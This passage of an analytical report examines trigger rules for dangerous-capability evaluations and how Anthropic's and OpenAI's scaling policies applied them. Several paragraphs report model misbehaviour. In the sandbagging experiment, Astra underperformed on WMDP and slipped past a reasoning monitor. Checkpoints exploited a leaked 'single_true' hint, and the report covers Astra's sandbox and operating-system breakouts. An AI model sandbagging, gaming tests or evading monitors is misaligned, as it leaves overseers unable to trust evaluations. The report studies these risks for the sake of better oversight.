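One of their theoretical results applies directly to suites with no crossings. If errors are more correlated for bad items than for good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a smaller majority. Dangerous models could fit this pattern, since poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance can affect every test. A suite with no crossings might then be more suspicious than one with a single crossing, and a rule that triggers when crossings reach a set number cannot reflect this.

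Li and Hai also suggest finding the range of cost ratios over which each rule is best and comparing it with the plausible range when the ratio is uncertain. Suppose a developer knows only that a miss is between 300 and 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At worst, a two-of-twenty rule does worse than the best rule by the equivalent of 71 false alarms per 1,000 models. The worst case for a three-of-twenty rule is 200, so requiring two crossings is the safer choice without better information.

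### Pricing the harm or capping the miss rate

Every trigger rule implies a judgment about how bad a missed trigger is relative to a false alarm. A developer who chooses three-of-twenty at a 2% base rate is acting as if a miss is between 310 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Stating this ratio openly lets others challenge it and helps the developer treat different dangers consistently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different steps toward harm and update them as evidence arrives. Such a network can combine test scores with information about attackers and defenses.

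Many of the formula's inputs don't exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that data on biological risk are scarce, and that experts have yet to estimate how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. If plausible cost ratios range from 100 to 10,000, the formula can justify requiring anywhere from one crossing to five. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this uncertainty to produce conveniently low risk estimates. Developers have similar latitude in estimating benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that the expected benefits of a release may conceivably outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

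The alternative is to cap the miss rate first and then choose the rule with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the cap. For the twenty tests at a latent correlation of 0.3, a cap of 1% leads to a three-of-twenty rule and a cap of 0.1% leads to an any-of rule. No rule meets a cap of 0.01%, so the suite isn't good enough for that cap. This method doesn't require a base rate or an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be.

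Supporters of setting the rule by error costs can reply that a cap on the miss rate also implicitly sets a cost ratio. At a 2% base rate, a 1% cap has the same effect as ruling out any cost ratio below 310. A fixed cap also doesn't account for how common dangerous models are. With a 1% miss rate, 0.2 dangerous models per 1,000 tested get through at a 2% base rate, compared with one per 1,000 at a 10% base rate.

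A cap can also conflict with other commitments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer can keep risk below a ceiling by pausing without losing its lead over rivals. The pause must start before risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to make resuming development acceptable, and end before the lead is gone. In one example, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the lead is only 12 months. The developer must then find another way to reduce risk or decide which commitment to break.

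These objections show that a cap involves a value judgment, but it can still limit the damage from a bad cost estimate. Several industries combine a cap with a weighing of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe a system in which risk above an upper limit is unacceptable. Between that limit and a lower one, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

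A developer could likewise cap the miss rate at 1% and use expected cost to choose among the rules that meet the cap. If it estimates that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula alone would give four required crossings, but the cap lowers that to three. If it estimates 2,000 times, the formula gives two, which already meets the cap. The cap therefore protects against underestimating the harm of a miss while still allowing a more cautious rule. For severe and irreversible harms, this combination seems better than either method alone, provided the developer tightens the cap as dangerous models become more common.

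### A cheap alarm before a costly one

A developer can respond differently to different alarms. In a graded system, an alarm in an inexpensive, sensitive first stage leads only to deeper testing, and the developer pauses only if that testing also finds danger. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could lead to extra in-depth evaluations, possibly by outside experts. Some developers already use early-warning thresholds this way.

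Suppose the first stage is the any-of rule, again with a latent correlation of 0.3 and a 2% base rate. The table compares second stages of different quality, assuming their errors are independent of the first stage's.

| Procedure | Deeper tests per 1,000 models | Needless pauses per 1,000 models | Missed triggers per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of twenty, immediate pause | 0 | 127 | 0.17 |
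| Any of twenty, then a test with 5% false alarms and 1% misses | 456 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Any of twenty, then a test with 5% false alarms and 30% misses | 456 | 22 | 6.0 |
| Any of twenty, then a coin toss | 456 | 218 | 10.0 |

With the good second stage, the developer avoids more than four-fifths of the needless pauses, and the number of dangerous models it misses rises only slightly. If a deeper test costs a tenth as much as a needless pause, this procedure beats every one-stage rule for cost ratios between about 60 and 1,100. Above that range, pausing immediately after two crossings is better because the second stage's 1% miss rate is too high. Cutting that miss rate to 0.2% would raise the upper limit to about 9,200.

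The second stage can cancel a correct alarm but can't recover a model that the first stage missed, so it must be good at detecting danger as well as raise few false alarms. After an any-of alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 4%. If a good second stage then finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,100. If the second stage misses 30% of dangerous models, as a single example test does, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 1 in 70. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, 1 in 2,100 is low enough to clear the model, but 1 in 70 is not.

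These figures are averages over all alarms. A model that crossed fifteen thresholds needs much stronger evidence of safety than one that crossed a single threshold, so the developer should use the first-stage results in the final decision. Using new tasks, scaffolds and graders in the second stage helps keep the two stages from sharing errors, as it does with retests.

A test may fail to detect what it was designed to detect, so a developer should try the second stage on models with known capabilities before letting it overrule an alarm. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automated checks on software built by an AI agent. Nine showed no detectable ability to distinguish broken builds from acceptable ones. A check designed to find blank screens detected none of 90 that human reviewers had labeled blank. Xu's sample came from one company over a short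 period.

The suite also recorded skipped checks as passes. Across four test runs, which may have shared some builds, the system skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds, where they mattered most, but on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. In a graded system, the first alarm should therefore stay in force if the second stage doesn't finish.

Graded responses also require precautions while the deeper tests run. The developer may need to postpone the release, restrict staff access to the model, secure its weights and stop further training. Suppose that, without such precautions, a tenth of the harm from a missed trigger occurs during the wait. In the example with the good second stage, the expected harm during the wait would be about nine times the expected harm from the models the procedure misses.

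These precautions are also a burden, even when the alarm is false. If 45% of safe models face a month of restrictions, staff may start to resent the first stage as much as they would have resented a pause. Telling staff how likely the danger is may help. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions when they received probabilities instead of only a best guess. A first-stage alarm could therefore state the estimated chance of danger, such as 4%, along with the precautions and a deadline for the deeper tests. If those tests find nothing, staff have less reason to conclude that the alarm was a mistake.

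## Which rules have AI developers used, and how did they work?

Anthropic (2023) published a policy that tied its AI development to dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has attached a false-alarm rate or a miss rate to its rules, but Anthropic's 2023 rule was specific enough for an outsider to calculate how it would have performed.

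### Three tasks out of five

Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Under an any-of rule, a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

To test for the second danger, Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to add an administration page to Flask, a web framework. Another was to build a simple program that spreads across nearly undefended machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. The threshold was passing at least half of the tasks, or three of the five.

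The table shows how often a model would reach that threshold if its attempts were independent and all had the same chance of success.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 18% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The trigger would usually fire for a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts. Anthropic intended it to be sensitive, and repeated testing would make it more sensitive. A model that stayed at a 5% success rate and was tested every quarter would have a 79% chance of setting it off within a year.

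Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic described the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks. That could mean the share of tasks passed, as in the appendix, or the share of attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would probably cross the threshold on the first reading but fall well below it on the second. The appendix is the better guide because it gives the counting method in detail.

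The policy was also unclear about what crossing the threshold meant. In the main text, a model over the threshold counted as an ASL-3 model, but in the section on testing, Anthropic described its tests as "warning signs" set below the level of real concern. Under the first reading, a crossing required the ASL-3 safeguards, while under the second the company could pause training, conclude that the test had been too strict, write new tests, update the policy and carry on without those safeguards.

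The policy's procedure for responding to a crossing included this second possibility. But in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic contrasts its later approach with "triggering higher safety standards automatically", which fits the stricter reading better. A trigger rule needs to specify which reading applies before a crossing occurs, because the two readings differ most when a crossing is inconvenient.

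### A buffer with room for one test

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in training methods. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It wanted the tests to trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so that no model would reach that point between tests.

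Suppose the tests should start to trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. If one test takes place just below 1 unit, the next comes just below 4, which leaves some room for training to continue while evaluators work. But if the second test fails to trigger, the next one comes near 16 units, far past the point where the danger begins.

Two tests fit within the buffer only if the first falls between 1 and 1.5 units. If the first test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 4 units on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is 29%. A sixteenfold buffer would be needed to guarantee a second test. The quarterly tests could help during slow training runs, but a fast run could go from 1 unit to 6 within three months. The sixfold buffer therefore protected against growth between tests but gave little protection against a missed trigger.

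After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. Anthropic (2026), on a page that records updates to the policy, lists four lapses:

- The latest tests finished three days late.
- Evaluators replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without a policy update, which the policy may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step.
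- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation and an unverified buffer both make missed triggers more likely. None of the four would obviously have caused false alarms.

In October 2024 the company rewrote the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because under the shorter interval staff had to run frequent tests instead of improving them. The change is reasonable if the extra time goes into larger and better tests. The company also dropped the sixfold figure, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

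Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", a capability level that prompts further testing. It had decided that the capabilities in question did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all. If that decision was right, any crossing of the old threshold would have been a false alarm, even if evaluators had measured it accurately.

These explanations are plausible, but the changes also gave Anthropic more time and discretion. To judge whether the changes were justified or merely convenient, an outsider would need to know how close Anthropic's models had come to the old threshold and what new evidence showed that it was too low.

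### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

The October 2024 rewrite also changed the default to a version of "dangerous until shown safe". Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. If it could not make that case, it had to strengthen its safeguards.

The new default mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards. In a post explaining its later policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that the company was very uncertain whether they had passed them. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

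Biology was the main difficulty. Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

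If nearly every new model crosses a test's threshold, whether dangerous or not, the test has a high false-alarm rate and a crossing is little evidence of danger. Under "dangerous until shown safe", evaluators can't use such a test to clear a model, so the safeguards stay in force until they find a more informative one. That can still be the right policy if the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic reports that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so the alarm was useful even though nobody has established whether it was true.

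Anthropic also narrowed the security that ASL-3 required once triggered. A revision that took effect on May 14, 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This kind of change doesn't affect the rates of false alarms or misses, but it reduces the protection that a correct alarm provides.

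### From preset tests to an overall argument

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. The company writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, its experts assess the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

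The threshold for automated AI research shows what a current rule looks like. Anthropic will consider it crossed if either of these is true:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires both of the following:
   - Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect, or has ever seen sustained, without significant help from AI.
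   - It is plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

This is an any-of rule with an all-of rule inside it. Suppose assessors make each of the three judgments independently, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate. If none of the conditions holds, the trigger fires 5.2% of the time. If AI could replace the staff and progress has also accelerated, the trigger fails to fire 15% of the time. But if only the acceleration condition holds, it fails to fire 48% of the time, because assessors have to recognize both parts of that condition.

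Requiring only that automation be a "plausible" cause reduces misses but increases false alarms. If it lowers the miss rate of the last judgment to 5%, the rule misses an acceleration 32% of the time. Letting the company act on progress that it "expects" should also shorten the detection delay, since a doubling could otherwise take many months to confirm.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it, because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to capture AI improvement that feeds on itself, and steady progress might continue without speeding up. But the rule now depends on the pace of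 the field as well as on what a model can do. A model that meets the threshold while computing budgets are growing might not meet it if they were shrinking.

Earlier in 2026, under the previous version, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A precaution that applies to every new model avoids the risk of a missed trigger, and an unnecessary report wastes little effort.

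The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. It now promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. The company says that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could determine how fast AI advances. It also doubts that one company could meet the highest security standards by itself.

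Some of the criticism concerns this loss of firm commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post accompanying the announcement, predicts that the loss will upset some readers. It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that this transparency still depends largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

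Anthropic's case against preset tests is strong when the tests are poor, because a precise error rate doesn't help much if the threshold is in the wrong place. The company also says its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. But an overall argument about a model's safety has no fixed number of tests or threshold crossings, so nobody can calculate how often it would clear a dangerous model. The people making the decision can also choose how much weight to give each result after seeing it.

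### OpenAI's four biology tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives unusually full results for one such decision. Four tests assess whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, mainly by measuring its knowledge of laboratory work and troubleshooting. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' performance. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success.

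| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Two of the four tests crossed their thresholds on the unadjusted scores, and three did on the adjusted scores. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. Either set of scores would have triggered a rule that required one or two tests to cross. Only the adjusted scores would have triggered a rule that required three, and neither set would have triggered a rule that required all four.

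The adjustment matters most for the tacit-knowledge test, where the two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60. Counting all 16 as successes is deliberately cautious, but Astra could reach the 80% threshold without all of them. It got about 86% of the other 44 questions right, and would still have exceeded the threshold if it could have answered the refused questions equally well. The refused questions could be harder, but Astra would need to know the answers to only ten of them to reach the threshold.

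The thresholds are reported to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is close to the third-highest score. In a random sample of 12, the third-highest scorer could plausibly rank anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all such experts, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

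OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have reached the limit of what these tests can measure. Astra crossed only one of the two tests that would remain, so a rule that requires one crossing would be triggered, but a rule that requires both would not. If OpenAI retires the tests, it should decide whether one crossing is enough before it sees the next model's scores.

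Another weakness of all four tests is that they consist of questions about laboratory work, not observations of people doing it. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies may eventually change its conclusion.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new. They measure skills related to designing new biological agents, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra crossed none of the thresholds, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards and did not apply the Critical ones. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

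Any k-of-n rule would give the same result, but the thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult. Astra fell short of what those people considered worrying, which is weaker evidence than falling short of a threshold calibrated on models with known capabilities.

### Astra's cyber alarm

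The clearest example of a trigger firing during development came in August 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

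OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

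The effects of this alarm are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face break-in. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one form of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It later explained that the two-week pause followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra. The effects of the stricter rules for Astra are clearer. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring, which also covered other models, added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

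On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced its final determination that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model to do so. OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws during training had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead.
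- The company therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.
- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and took control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI's follow-up therefore supports the view that the August alarm was correct. The finding is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. The new ExploitBench also addressed the most obvious source of a false alarm, and successful attacks on real software are stronger evidence than a high score on old questions.

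The exact threshold is still open to some doubt. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, but its first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, so someone has to judge how far success on a few targets carries over to others. Even so, treating the model as Critical was the safer choice, because waiting for successful attacks on many systems would have delayed the safeguards.

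Although the alarm about Astra's capability was correct, OpenAI released the model to the public on September 3 after concluding that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, it gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A correct alarm about a model can therefore lead to safeguards that raise many smaller false alarms when people use it.

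OpenAI also adopted a much faster trigger rule for its internal monitoring. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule specifies who acts, by when, and what happens if the evidence remains unclear, while OpenAI's capability thresholds leave more of this to judgment.

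### Clearances that nobody checks

Astra's alarm led to weeks of further testing, so OpenAI could find out whether it was true. Developers usually don't test nearly as much after an evaluation clears a model. They therefore learn more about their false alarms than about their missed triggers, and having no known misses is only weak evidence that the miss rate is low.

The Hugging Face break-in may point to a missed trigger. No model before Astra had received a Critical rating, but at least one of the models that broke in arguably met OpenAI's second condition for that rating, if Hugging Face's systems count as well defended and the attack counts as a new strategy. The public evidence doesn't settle either point.

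Deliberate underperformance could also produce a false clearance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do worse on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With a threshold of 80%, this drop would have cleared a model that should have been flagged. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it underperforms without being told to.

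### Checkpoints and results that would change the decision

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them, because such models can look less capable than they will become. Its 2026 policy has no fixed schedule for testing checkpoints.

OpenAI's account of Astra's biology tests mentions checkpoints but doesn't give their number or a rule for combining their results. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint and another trained to refuse less. The pre-release version scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, excluding questions it refused, which is also far above the 31% threshold. However, the versions are closely related and answered the same questions, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

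A flaw in a test can also affect some checkpoints and not others. In one test, evaluators asked the model to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target but did not tell it that only one was correct. Some interim checkpoints worked this out from a variable name that included "single_true". A developer comparing scores across checkpoints could have mistaken use of this clue for growing biological skill, or failure to use it for a decline in that skill. OpenAI has since decided to retire the test.

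The biology section also doesn't specify how many crossings would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would still have treated Astra as High with two crossings or one. It does give a threshold for each test, so readers can apply their own rule, which they couldn't do with an overall argument alone.

Both companies now rely more on structured arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing a certain kind of frontier training run. It describes full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, as a long-term goal.

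Such arguments would be easier to check if developers wrote down, before testing each model, which results would change their decision. They would not have to predict future tests, so this would largely avoid Anthropic's objection to preset rules. For Astra's four biology tests, the rule could have been one sentence: "We will apply the High safeguards if at least two adjusted scores cross their thresholds." OpenAI could still have departed from it, but would have had to explain why.

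| Rule | Who decides | Testing schedule | Stated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: substantial misuse risk, or at least half of the autonomy tasks passed | Preset threshold for autonomy; the company reviews a crossing, and the board approves policy changes | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | None, though readers can calculate some for the autonomy tasks |
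| Anthropic, October 2024: safeguards unless the company can show that the model is far enough from a threshold | Company decision-makers, using a report on the model's capabilities | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026: overall argument about each threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on risks from other developers' models | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | None |
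| OpenAI, High level in biology: overall judgment based on four tests and other evidence | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | For Astra, before release | None |
| OpenAI, Critical level in cybersecurity: either of two capabilities | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | For Astra, during development and again before release | None |
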